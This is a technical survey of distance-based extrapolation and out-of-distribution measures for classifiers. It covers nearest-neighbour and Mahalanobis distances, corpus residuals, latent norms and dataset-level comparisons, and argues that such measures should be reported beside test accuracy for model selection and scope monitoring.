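# Distance-Based Extrapolation Measures as a Complement to Test Accuracy in Model Selection and Scope Monitoring

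## Why high test accuracy can hide extrapolation

A distance-based extrapolation measure shows how far a machine-learning model's new inputs lie from known examples. People who choose between models or monitor one in use mostly rely on test accuracy, the fraction of labelled test cases that the model gets right. Inputs that arrive after release seldom come with the correct answers needed to calculate accuracy, but their distance can be calculated without those answers. Gurpreet Johl's undated, unpublished research paper, *Quantifying a Global Measure of Confidence Using the Simplex Method*, proposes reporting the two measures together. Most of the evidence on whether that would help comes from other research, chiefly on detecting unfamiliar inputs and estimating accuracy without labels.

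### What a held-out test assumes

A model can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them means little. The usual remedy is to hold out part of the labelled data, train on the rest, and score the model on the held-out part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, write that the held-out data should be statistically identical to the training data without being literally identical. The held-out score is therefore a fair estimate of future accuracy only if future inputs come from the same probability distribution, with the same mix of common and rare cases.

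Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution. For a model trained on one hospital's chest X-rays, an X-ray taken next week on the same machine is an example. Inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), such as an X-ray from a different scanner with a different exposure or, more drastically, a photograph of a cat. The fraction of OOD inputs in a test set or data stream is its OOD share, written π.

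Distributions can shift in more than one way. Under covariate shift, the inputs change, but the classes and the rule that links inputs to labels stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. A stop sign looks darker at night, but its correct label is the same. Semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, which has no correct label for it.

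Most of these distances are between points in a model's latent space. A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, one per layer, and the final layer uses the list from the last hidden layer to pick a class. The numbers in that list serve as coordinates, so each input corresponds to a point. If the last hidden layer had only two units, one could plot a set of handwritten digits on paper and would expect the 0s to gather in one region and the 1s in another. Real networks use more coordinates; the radar-image classifiers of Rainey and colleagues have 256.

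*To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) uses a strict geometric definition of extrapolation. A model extrapolates when an input falls outside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of training examples. If the patients in a training set were between 25 and 60 years old, a 70-year-old patient is outside the hull. So is a 50-year-old Hispanic patient if all the Hispanic patients in the set were between 30 and 40, even though neither the age nor the ethnicity is new on its own. With dozens of variables, such gaps are very hard to spot by eye.

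The strict definition of extrapolation flags too many inputs to be a useful warning. Yousefzadeh and Cao found that a considerable portion of ordinary test samples in several standard data sets lie outside the hull, and they warn that an input can be outside it without being out-of-distribution. It makes more sense to measure how far an input extrapolates than to check only whether it does. An extrapolation measure does this for one input or a whole data set, relative to a reference set of known samples, usually the training or validation data.

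### A random split contains nothing unfamiliar

Suppose a stream of inputs has OOD share π. Overall accuracy is then a weighted average:

accuracy = (1 − π) × accuracy on in-distribution inputs + π × accuracy on OOD inputs

A test set split at random from the training data has no unfamiliar inputs, so π = 0 and the second term vanishes. The score on such a set doesn't measure accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. A model might be right on 98% of familiar inputs and 60% of unfamiliar ones. It would score 98% on the held-out test, but in a setting where 30% of inputs are unfamiliar, its accuracy would be 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 60% = 86.6%. Adding more cases from the same source to the test set doesn't help, because π stays at zero.

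This problem is best documented in medicine, because hospitals differ and researchers distinguish internal from external validation. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that in internal validation, the test cases share the hospital, time period and ethnic make-up of the training cases. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive-care patients. Only 84 (14.7%) tested the model at a hospital that had contributed no development data. The studies usually measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC was lower at the new hospitals by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases.

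Unfamiliar inputs probably don't account for all of that loss. Hospitals also differ in how they treat and document patients, and a different case mix can move AUROC in either direction; in 5.5% of cases it rose by more than 0.05. Still, the drop could not be seen in the internal test results, and sometimes those results don't help in choosing a model either. *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification* compared models that detect heart murmurs from sound recordings. Nine deep networks had internal AUROCs between about 0.82 and 0.90, but their results diverged sharply on two outside data sets. Two older kinds of model, with internal scores of 0.670 and 0.690, fell to 0.305 and 0.324 on one of those sets, which is worse than guessing.

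### Right answers by accident

Labelled data from the new setting can show how accurate the model is on those data, but not why it is that accurate, which matters for deciding what to do next.

Johl's example is a detector of the handwritten digit 1 that was trained only on 0s and 1s. Given a 2, it can answer only "1" or "not 1", and "not 1" counts as correct. Suppose the detector is 99% accurate on both 0s and 1s, and the test set is half 0s and half 1s. If we replace every 0 with a 2, half the test set is a digit the detector was not trained on (π = 0.5). If the detector labels 90% of the 2s "not 1", its accuracy is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 90% = 94.5%. This is 4.5 points lower than before, but still high enough that many people would deploy the model without checking further.

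These correct answers are accidental. Training only requires a feature that separates 0s from 1s, such as the width of the figure, so the network doesn't have to learn what a 2 looks like. It classifies a 2 correctly because a 2 happens to be wide. In many people's handwriting a 7 is little more than a slanted stroke, so the network might well misclassify it. Li and colleagues note that classifiers in general are not pushed to learn features that don't help tell the training classes apart. A thousand correctly classified 2s are therefore rather poor evidence about how the network will handle 7s, even though a thousand correctly classified 0s are good evidence about the next 0.

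(Whether the 2s count as covariate or semantic shift depends on how one names the classes. As digits they are a new class. As instances of "not 1" they are a new kind of input to an old class, which is why a correct answer exists at all.)

High accuracy far from the training data may reflect real generalisation, which is what people want from a model, or a lucky shortcut. Calling it an accident arguably assumes the answer. Rainey and colleagues, who trained 50 radar-image classifiers, conclude that data can be "in-task", meaning that the model still does its job on them, without being in-distribution. Neither accuracy alone nor distance can distinguish generalisation from a lucky shortcut, but a large distance can show that both explanations need to be considered.

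### The luckiest of twenty models

Small test sets add a problem that has nothing to do with unfamiliar inputs. Take 20 models, each of which is truly 80% accurate, and test each on 100 cases. The standard error of a single score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. If the 20 scores are independent and roughly normal, the largest of them lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean:

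80 + 1.87 × 4 ≈ 87.5%

An exact binomial calculation puts the expected top score at about 87.2%. A given model has only about a 2.5% chance of getting 88 or more cases right, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 40%. Reporting the top scorer's result therefore overstates its accuracy by more than seven points on average, and the model should score about 80% on fresh cases. The overstatement shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the test set's size, so with 10,000 cases it would be about 0.75 points.

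The independence assumption makes this close to a worst case. Real candidates are scored on the same test cases and tend to get the same ones wrong, so much of the luck is shared and favors none of them. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the bonus is multiplied by √(1 − ρ); at ρ = 0.75 it halves, to about 3.7 points. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect in their own software, which tries dozens of models automatically and had mistakenly been picking the winner on the test set. A formula that ignores the shared cases predicted an inflation of 1.30 accuracy points, but the measured inflation was at most 0.27. Even that mattered, because the margins between competing systems were smaller still. When the software picked the winner on a separate validation set instead, the share of data sets on which it beat the other systems fell from 37.5% to 32.7%.

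Public rankings of language models show the same effect. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated it in *SOTA or Luck?* by repeatedly resampling the tasks and re-ranking the models. On a customer-service benchmark with 50 tasks and seven models, correcting for it lowers the leader's score from 69.0% to 65.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software-engineering tasks and 173 entries, the correction is only 0.9 points, but seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

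Some published gains in accuracy may be due to chance. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from a leading 2023 medical-imaging conference, more than 80% of which claimed that a new method beat its rivals. Among the classification papers, the median test set had 500 images and the typical gain in accuracy was one percentage point. For each paper, the team estimated the probability that the top-ranked method is not actually better than the runner-up. That probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 30% in 58% of them. A claim with a 30% chance of being wrong is still probably right, so these percentages are not shares of false claims. Without image-by-image results, the team had to estimate from other data how often two models are right on the same images, but its conclusion held when it varied that estimate.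 The team calculated that supporting a gain of one percentage point would take a test set of at least about 4,000 images, eight times the median.

### Two numbers and four questions

Johl proposes computing accuracy and an extrapolation measure on the same data, reporting both, and treating high accuracy combined with high extrapolation as a reason for caution. The motivating example is a cancer classifier trained only on lung images, whose user doesn't know this and applies it to other tissue. Its accuracy might stay high there for a while. Yousefzadeh and Cao ask for a similar check on individual cases, with the model reporting to the physician when a patient lies outside its training data, and in which respects.

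The proposal addresses accidental success better than the other problems with accuracy, because the distance of the 2s from the known digits doesn't depend on whether the detector's answers happen to be right. The measure should be low on a random split, which is correct, and it becomes informative only on inputs from the place where the model will be used. It doesn't help with luck, although Johl uses the lucky model as a motivation. A model that got lucky on familiar cases has an inflated score and a small distance, so it looks good on both measures. Testing on more cases, or fresh ones, would fix that. People may also ignore the distance. Johl cites an experiment by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin in which people said they went by a model's confidence but in fact followed the model with the highest accuracy.

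Whether distance earns its place beside accuracy depends on what one wants from it, and researchers have often tested one thing while promising another. Four questions need separate evidence:

- Is the input unfamiliar?
- Is the prediction wrong?
- Which of several models is better?
- Is the model in use within its intended scope, that is, the inputs, users, setting and decisions for which its makers designed and tested it?

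A model may correctly read an unfamiliar night-time road sign, yet quite likely misread a sloppy 4 that looks like a 9, even though that input is familiar. A monitoring method can therefore be very good at spotting foreign images and still miss most of a model's errors. For this reason, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) proposes judging monitoring methods by the wrong predictions they catch. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes detecting distribution shift as a surrogate that has replaced the real task of detecting failures.

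Distances are hard to compare across models because each network has its own latent space with its own scale. A distance of 5 in one network does not necessarily mean more extrapolation than a distance of 3 in another. Johl therefore requires consistent scaling when the measure is used to compare models. Even with consistent scaling, we would still need evidence that the model with the smaller distance is more accurate.

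A system's scope depends on what it was designed for, not on the statistics of its training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish the conditions engineers built a system for from the distribution of its training data, and point out that in principle either can extend beyond the other. Hodge and colleagues illustrate one direction with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside its scope, while a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images is inside it, even though the detector may never have learned that sign. Both signs could lie equally far from the reference set. For the other direction, suppose a model is designed to sort emergency patients by urgency, and an insurer runs it on the same patients' X-rays to set premiums. Every input is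 familiar, but the use is out of scope. The term "out-of-model-scope", coined by Guérin and colleagues, can be misleading here because it refers to inputs a model gets wrong, regardless of what the designers intended.

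## How the distance measures are computed

To compute any distance-based measure, one first runs the reference inputs through the trained network once and stores the vector that the last hidden layer produces for each. Running a new input through the same network gives its vector. The measure is a number calculated from the positions of the new vector and the reference vectors. In the formulas below, h is the latent vector of the new input, h₁ to hₙ are the reference vectors, and ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

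### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The simplest rule is to measure how far the new point lies from the nearest known points. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, turned this into a detector with five steps:

1. Divide every reference vector by its own length, zᵢ = hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖, so that all vectors have length 1 and differ only in direction.
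2. Do the same to the new vector, z = h / ‖h‖.
3. Compute the distance ‖z − zᵢ‖ to every reference vector and sort the results from smallest to largest.
4. Take the k-th distance on the list. This is the nearest-neighbour distance, r_k.
5. Flag the input as out-of-distribution if r_k exceeds a threshold T.

A k above 1 protects against a single stray reference vector that happens to lie next to an unfamiliar input. The threshold comes from known data alone. Sun and colleagues choose it so that a high share of in-distribution inputs, typically 95%, pass. Rainey and colleagues spell out one way to do this. For each of the n reference vectors, they find the distance to its own k-th neighbour in the set. They sort these n distances and take the one at position (1 − α)n, where α is the share of familiar inputs that one accepts flagging by mistake. With 10,000 reference vectors and α = 1%, T is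 the 9,900th smallest distance. (One has to leave each vector out of its own list of neighbours, since otherwise its nearest neighbour is itself, at distance zero.)

This rule requires no assumption about the shape of the cloud of reference vectors. One must store the vectors and search them for every new input, but fast search software makes the search quick.

### Distance to a class mean

The Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored cloud with a summary of it. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give the usual recipe. First compute the mean μ_c of the reference vectors in each class c. Then compute a covariance matrix S, which records how much the vectors vary around their class means in each direction, averaged over all classes. The distance from h to class c is

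D_c(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and the score of the input is the smallest D_c over all classes. The inverse S⁻¹ divides each deviation by the variance in its direction. If the known data have a standard deviation of 2 along one direction and 0.5 along another, a shift of 1 adds 1/4 to D along the wide direction and 4 along the narrow one. Strictly, D is a squared distance. Taking the root wouldn't change how it ranks inputs, but it would change an average over many of them.

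The recipe assumes that every class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Neither assumption is quite true. Sun and colleagues ran a standard normality test on the vectors of each class, and the vectors failed it. The inverse of S can also be numerically unstable because S has so many entries. A layer with 2,048 units requires about 2.1 million separate variances and covariances.

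A common variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, compares how well an input fits each class with how well it fits the reference data as a whole. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) writes it as D_c(h) − D₀(h), where D₀ uses the mean and covariance of all reference vectors, regardless of class. Subtracting D₀ lowers the score of an input that is unusual for the data set as a whole but no more unusual for its class.

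### Distance to the nearest mixture

The measure behind Johl's proposal comes from work on explaining predictions. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) introduced SimplEx, which rebuilds a new input's latent vector as a weighted average of the latent vectors of known examples. A doctor could then read a prognosis as, say, 60% patient A and 40% patient B. The user chooses the known examples, which make up the corpus. All the possible weighted averages form the corpus's convex hull in latent space.

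If h lies outside the hull, no mixture matches it exactly, and the gap that remains is the corpus residual:

r(h) = the minimum of ‖h − (w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ)‖, with all weights wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1

To find the weights, SimplEx starts with equal weights, computes the squared gap, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap, and repeats. It keeps the weights valid by adjusting unrestricted numbers and converting them with the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Sometimes several mixtures fit equally well. For example, a corpus vector exactly halfway between two others can replace an equal mix of them. The residual is the same whichever of these mixtures the algorithm finds.

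Averaging the inputs themselves would not work. Half of one digit laid over half of another is a double exposure, and because the hidden layers are not linear, the network's output for it is generally not halfway between its outputs for the two digits. The last step of most classifiers, however, is linear. It multiplies the latent vector by a fixed matrix A to get one score per class (a constant term makes no difference), so

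A(w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ) = w₁Ah₁ + … + wₙAhₙ

A mixture that reproduces the latent vector therefore reproduces the class scores too, with the same weights. When the match is imperfect, the residual limits the error. Crabbé and colleagues prove that if ĥ is the best mixture, then

‖Ah − Aĥ‖ ≤ ‖A‖ × r(h)

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The guarantee applies to the scores before the network converts them into probabilities.

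With a corpus of 1,000 handwritten digits, Crabbé and colleagues reproduced the latent vectors of new digits almost perfectly as mixtures of about five corpus members each. Such a close fit is useful for explanation but less clearly useful for measuring extrapolation, because a small residual means that known examples account for the output, and this can be true even when the input resembles none of them.

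### Four known points and two new ones

The problem appears in a small network with two units in its last hidden layer and four reference vectors: (4, 0) and (5, 0) from one class, and (0, 4) and (0, 5) from the other. Johl found roughly this layout in the digit detector, with the 0s along one axis, the 1s along the other, and the unseen 2s in between.

The new input (7, 0) is an extreme case of a familiar kind, far out along the axis of its class. Another new input, (2, 2), lies between the classes, where there was no training data. A useful measure should rate (2, 2) as less familiar than (7, 0).

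| Measure | (7, 0), familiar | (2, 2), unfamiliar | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus residual | 2 | 0 | wrong |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, k = 1 | 2 | 2.83 | right |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, k = 2 | 3 | 2.83 | wrong |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | 50 | 82 | right |
| Length of the vector (short = unfamiliar) | 7 | 2.83 | right |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, unit length, k = 1 | 0 | 0.77 | right |
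| Corpus residual, unit length | 0 | 0.29 | right |

The residual of (2, 2) is zero because the point is half of (4, 0) plus half of (0, 4), so this unfamiliar input looks familiar on the residual alone. For (7, 0), the best available mixture is (5, 0) on its own, which leaves a residual of 2. Suppose the network's linear output layer decides between the classes by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. It scores (4, 0) at +4 and (0, 4) at −4. Because the layer is linear, it scores their average, (2, 2), at 0, which gives the network no basis for choosing a class even though the residual is zero.

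Johl noticed the same thing in the digit detector, where the 2s had smaller residuals than the known digits. The failure doesn't always occur. Crabbé and colleagues, using an American corpus, were fairly successful at picking out British patients by their residuals. In a layer with hundreds of units, a point can leave the hull in many more directions than in two dimensions, so the failure is probably less common.

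For the Mahalanobis distance, the class means are (4.5, 0) and (0, 4.5), and the shared variance is 0.125 in both directions. The point (7, 0) is 2.5 from its class mean, so D = 2.5² / 0.125 = 50. For (2, 2), D = (2.5² + 2²) / 0.125 = 82. This correctly ranks (2, 2) as farther away, but each reference vector has a D of only 2, so any sensible threshold would flag both points. The relative version widens the gap, giving 22.6 for (7, 0) and 81 for (2, 2).

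The distances to the other class are also informative. The point (2, 2) is at a distance of 82 from both means, while (7, 0) is at 50 from one and 554 from the other. *MahaVar* (2026) adds the variance of the class distances as a signal, since a familiar input tends to be close to one class mean and far from the rest. The signal is weaker in some transformer networks, which have 768 units in the layer but 1,000 classes to separate. The means of 1,000 classes can all be equally far from one another only in a space of at least 999 dimensions.

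### From single inputs to a whole data set

To set a distance beside test accuracy, one needs a single number for the whole data set. The obvious candidate is the mean distance. Johl's version averages the corpus residuals:

r_norm = (r(h₁) + … + r(hₙ)) / n, taken over the n test inputs

A mean can't distinguish a data set in which every input is slightly odd from one in which a few inputs are very odd. The flag rate, the fraction of inputs whose distance exceeds the threshold, separates these cases better, but it is not an estimate of the OOD share. If the threshold flags a fraction α of familiar inputs and a fraction d of unfamiliar ones, then

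flag rate = (1 − π) × α + π × d

With α = 5%, d = 90% and an OOD share π of 2%, the flag rate is 6.7%, and only about a quarter of the flagged inputs are out of distribution. Solving the equation for π requires knowing d, which depends on the kind of unfamiliar input.

Johl also proposes measures that don't use the residual at all. Stack the latent vectors of the test set as the rows of a matrix H, and take its norm:

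h_norm = ‖H‖ = √(‖h₁‖² + … + ‖hₙ‖²)

This is a distance from the origin, not from the reference set. The idea is that training pushes known classes outwards along their own directions, while unfamiliar inputs stay near the centre, so h_norm should fall as the OOD share rises. To give it a scale, Johl divides by the same norm for a validation set, after replacing each validation vector with its SimplEx approximation:

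h_rel = h_norm of the test set / h_norm of the approximated validation set

Johl takes a value of 1 to mean that the test set resembles the validation data, and a lower value to mean that the test set contains more unfamiliar inputs.

The norm sums over the samples, so it grows with their number. Four times as many vectors of the same lengths give twice the norm. (Johl's notation could also mean the largest singular value of H, which grows in the same way.) A test set of 250 perfectly familiar inputs would score 0.5 against a validation set of 1,000, which would wrongly indicate severe extrapolation. The comparison therefore requires either sets of equal size or dividing each norm by √n, where n is the number of samples in the set, to get a typical vector length.

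Even after that correction, opposite errors can cancel. In the four-point example, the root-mean-square length is 4.53 for the reference vectors and 5.34 for a test set of (7, 0) and (2, 2). The ratio is 1.18, even though half of the test set is unfamiliar.

Two further variants split the data. The class-wise norm groups the test inputs by predicted class, computes the norm of each group and averages the results, weighted by group size:

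h_classwise = Σ_c (n_c / n) × ‖H_c‖

Here n_c is the number of inputs that the model assigns to class c, and H_c holds their vectors. Because each group's norm depends on its size, the weighted sum changes with the class proportions. If all vectors have the same length, a test set with a 90/10 split between two classes scores 1.25 times as high as an equally large set with a 50/50 split, even though it contains no unfamiliar inputs. The direction-wise norm uses the same weighted sum but keeps only one coordinate per class, the one that varied least in the validation data. Known inputs should have little but noise in that coordinate, so in this variant a higher value indicates unfamiliar inputs. This variant works only if the direction of least variation lines up with one of the network's axes, and Johl suggests using the covariance matrix to find that direction in larger networks.

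Other measures compare two clouds of vectors as wholes. The Fréchet distance summarises each cloud by its mean and covariance. With μ and S for the reference set and μ′ and S′ for the test set,

d² = ‖μ − μ′‖² + trace(S + S′ − 2(SS′)^½)

The first term measures how far the centre has moved, and the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) measures how much the spread has changed. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Johl lists among comparisons for future work, needs a kernel, a function κ(a, b) that says how similar two vectors are:

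MMD² = average κ within the reference set + average κ within the test set − 2 × average κ between the two

If the clouds coincide, the three terms cancel. The choice of kernel can change which test set has the larger MMD. Suppose an unfamiliar test set consists only of copies of (2, 2), and a familiar one has equal numbers of (7, 0) and (0, 7). With the simplest kernel, the product aᵀb, MMD reduces to the distance between the two means, which is 0.35 for the unfamiliar set and 1.77 for the familiar one, so the sets are ranked in the wrong order. A Gaussian kernel of width 1 ranks them correctly, with an MMD² of 1.38 for the unfamiliar set and 0.83 for the familiar one.

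The Fréchet distance also ranks these two sets correctly, at 3.24 and 2.51. But a test set containing only the reference vectors (4, 0) and (5, 0) scores 4.30, higher than both, because a whole class is missing. A nearest-neighbour distance at k = 1 would be zero for both inputs. All measures like the Fréchet distance respond to a change in the class mix as well as to unfamiliar inputs.

### Whether to keep the length

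Dividing each vector by its length often affects the results more than any other choice. Researchers usually judge a detector by its miss rate (FPR95), the share of foreign images that pass as familiar when the threshold lets 95% of familiar images pass. Guessing gives a miss rate of 95%. For a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues missed about 99% of foreign images with raw vectors and 38.5% with unit-length vectors. The familiar images had longer vectors than the foreign ones, so raw distances among familiar images were large, and the foreign images looked closer.

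The Mahalanobis distance has a related weakness. Müller and Hein found that in many networks the vectors vary in length far more than a Gaussian cloud would allow, and that inputs with short vectors get small distances whether they are familiar or not. Nearly blank images, which activate the network only weakly, could therefore pass as familiar. In one network the detector failed 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images. Dividing each vector by its length before computing the means and the covariance reduced the failures to zero. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five collections of foreign images, the same step lowered the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%, and in one network from 95.5% to 44.5%. Three networks got worse, by 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points. Two of them were trained with a recipe that already keeps the lengths from varying too much.

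Full scaling isn't always best. Janiak and colleagues divide each vector h by a power of its length, giving h / ‖h‖^β, so that β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 gives it unit length. In the four-point example, β = 0.5 gives nearest-neighbour distances of 0.41 for (7, 0) and 1.44 for (2, 2). The best β differs between networks and data sets, but they can choose it from familiar data alone, using two properties of the reference cloud: how many directions it spreads in locally, and how quickly the variance within classes falls off from one direction to the next. The β they choose typically works better than either 0 or 1.

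Scaling also affects which measures Johl can use to compare models. Multiplying every number in the last hidden layer by ten and dividing the output weights by ten leaves a network's predictions unchanged but makes its raw nearest-neighbour distances, residuals and latent norms ten times larger. The unit-length distance, the Mahalanobis distance and Johl's ratio stay the same. A measure that changes under this rescaling can't be used to compare two networks, although staying the same doesn't make two differently shaped latent spaces comparable.

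Scaling the vectors to unit length doesn't help the latent norms, however, because h_norm then equals √n for any data set. These measures rely entirely on vector length, which the better detectors discard. They also require unfamiliar inputs to have shorter vectors. This was true in the networks Sun and colleagues examined, but Müller and Hein report that it isn't true in general.

Whether nearest neighbours or class means work better is unsettled. With one ImageNet network, Sun and colleagues measured miss rates of 54.7% for nearest neighbours and 87.4% for the raw Mahalanobis distance. Over Müller and Hein's 44 networks, the raw Mahalanobis distance did better, averaging 42.5% against 48.9% for nearest neighbours. The relative Mahalanobis distance was slightly better than the plain one on raw vectors (41.8% against 42.5%) but clearly worse on unit-length vectors (38.9% against 34.9%).

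### Reference set, k, layer and threshold

The reference set can be small. When Sun and colleagues kept only 1% of the ImageNet training images, the miss rate rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. The best k fell in proportion, from 1,000 with the full set, which has about 1,000 images per class, to 10 with the 1% sample. The four-point example shows why k should not exceed the number of reference vectors per class. It has two per class, so the third neighbour of (7, 0) belongs to the other class, and at k = 3 even the unit-length distances are in the wrong order, 1.41 against 0.77.

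Adding reference vectors can lower but never raise the residual or a nearest-neighbour distance with fixed k, so two distances are comparable only if they come from reference sets of similar size and make-up. The residual is also the measure most sensitive to a single bad vector. If (10, 10) is added to the four reference points, (5, 5) falls inside the hull and has a residual of zero, although its nearest reference vector is still 5 away. A bad vector affects a nearest-neighbour distance only if it lies close to the point being measured.

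Some recent refinements clean the reference set instead of changing the distance. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that extreme reference vectors lie closer to some foreign images than to familiar ones. For each coordinate, they set a limit at a percentile of the deviations from the reference set's mean, and clip any value beyond the limit back to it. This lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's miss rate by 5.65 points on a collection of plant and animal photographs that resemble the training data, but did little or nothing on texture images, which are easier to tell apart. Clipping too much makes detection worse, because the clipped values contain useful information. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) deals with wrong training labels. It removes the effect of this noise from the reference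 vectors before measuring nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances to them. Cleaning is worthwhile, but the gain in Liu and colleagues' test is small compared with the effect of scaling in the worst cases.

The evidence on layers is mixed. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) compared single layers in networks that had no training for the specific task, and found the final one the most reliable. Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that some earlier layers do better, but not the same ones for every shift. Early layers, which respond to edges and textures, were good at spotting blurred or noisy images, while later layers were better for new classes. If one could pick the best layer with hindsight, AUROC would rise from 0.876 to 0.903 on similar foreign images and from 0.912 to 0.960 on dissimilar ones. (They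 used an energy score, which depends on the size of a layer's activations, not on a distance.)

Nobody has that hindsight in practice, so the alternative is to combine layers. *TrustMix* (2026) averages the Mahalanobis distance over several layers and reports a better signal in deeper networks. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests on a fairly shallow network, an older method that combines Mahalanobis distances across layers reached an AUROC of only 0.604 on similar images. Combining layers may help only in deep networks, or the result may depend on how they are combined. The corpus residual leaves less choice of layer, because only the last hidden layer maps linearly to the output. In any earlier layer, the mixture weights no longer carry over to the class scores.

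The threshold affects the flag rate but not the mean distance. It should be set using familiar inputs that the network did not train on. A network usually fits its training examples more tightly than new ones, so a threshold based on training examples will flag too many new familiar inputs. Rainey and colleagues set α at 1% in their radar experiment, and their four networks flagged between 1.0% and 1.7% of new familiar images, close to the target.

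The same four networks differed only in their random starting weights, but they flagged very different shares of images that were unlike the training data. At k = 1, one network flagged 48.3% of a set of simulated radar images that lacked the training images' noise, and another flagged 92.0%. Raising k from 1 to 100 never changed a network's flag rate on these images by more than nine percentage points. Retraining a model on the same data can therefore change its flag rate far more than changing k does.

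## What theory says a distance can reveal

For a fixed network, reference set and threshold, simple algebra shows that an average distance changes almost automatically with the OOD share π, but one usually can't calculate π from the average.

### Why the mean moves in a straight line

Take any number that one can compute for each input separately, such as its corpus residual, its nearest-neighbour distance or its squared latent length. Call its average m_in over in-distribution inputs and m_out over OOD inputs. Of n samples, (1 − π)n are in-distribution and contribute m_in each on average, and the other πn contribute m_out each. Adding these up and dividing by n gives

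m = (1 − π) × m_in + π × m_out = m_in + π × (m_out − m_in)

The earlier formula for overall accuracy is a special case, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

As the share π grows, the average m moves along a straight line with slope m_out − m_in. This holds for every network and every per-sample measure, good or bad. Apart from sampling noise, the average tracks the share unless the two means are equal. When an experiment varies the share, as Johl's did, a straight line is therefore partly due to arithmetic, and the slope is more informative.

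The line stays straight only while the kind of OOD input stays the same. If the first OOD inputs in a stream are 2s and the later ones are 7s, m_out changes. The mean can even stay the same while the OOD share triples. With m_in = 1.0, a 10% share of OOD inputs averaging 0.4 lowers the mean by 0.06, and so does a 30% share averaging 0.8.

As usually computed, measures of a whole data set are not linear in π, the share of unfamiliar inputs. Johl's latent norm is the square root of a sum of squares, so only its square is linear in π. If unfamiliar vectors are half as long as familiar ones, the ratio of the test set's norm to that of an equally large familiar set is √(1 − 0.75π), which is 0.96 when π is 10% and 0.79 when π is 50%. Maximum mean discrepancy is proportional to π, but people usually compute its square, which is proportional to π². When π is 10%, the square is only 1% of its value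 for an entirely unfamiliar test set.

### One reading fits many shares

Solving the identity for the share gives

π = (m_in − m) / (m_in − m_out)

We can measure the in-distribution mean, m_in, on familiar data and the stream's mean, m, but the OOD mean, m_out, depends on OOD inputs that nobody has labelled. Suppose m_in is 1.0 and m is 0.9. If m_out is 0.4, the OOD share of the stream is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. If m_out is 0.8, the share is 0.1/0.2, or one half. If m_out is 0.9, the whole stream is OOD.

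A small gap between the means also makes the implied share more sensitive to sampling noise. If individual values have a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of 1,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.0095. An error of that size moves the implied share by 1.6 percentage points when the OOD mean is 0.4, and by 4.7 points when it is 0.8.

Flag rates have the same problem. With α as the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs and d as the detection rate on OOD inputs, the earlier flag-rate equation becomes

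π = (flag rate − α) / (d − α)

With α = 5% and a flag rate of 14%, the implied share depends on d as follows:

| Detection rate d | Implied OOD share |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 23% | 50% |
| 14% | 100% |

One could estimate d on a collection of foreign inputs, but the estimate holds only for that collection and that network. For the two most different radar networks of Rainey and colleagues, d was 48.3% and 92.0%. With α = 1% and a flag rate of 10%, the implied shares of foreign inputs are 19% and 9.9%.

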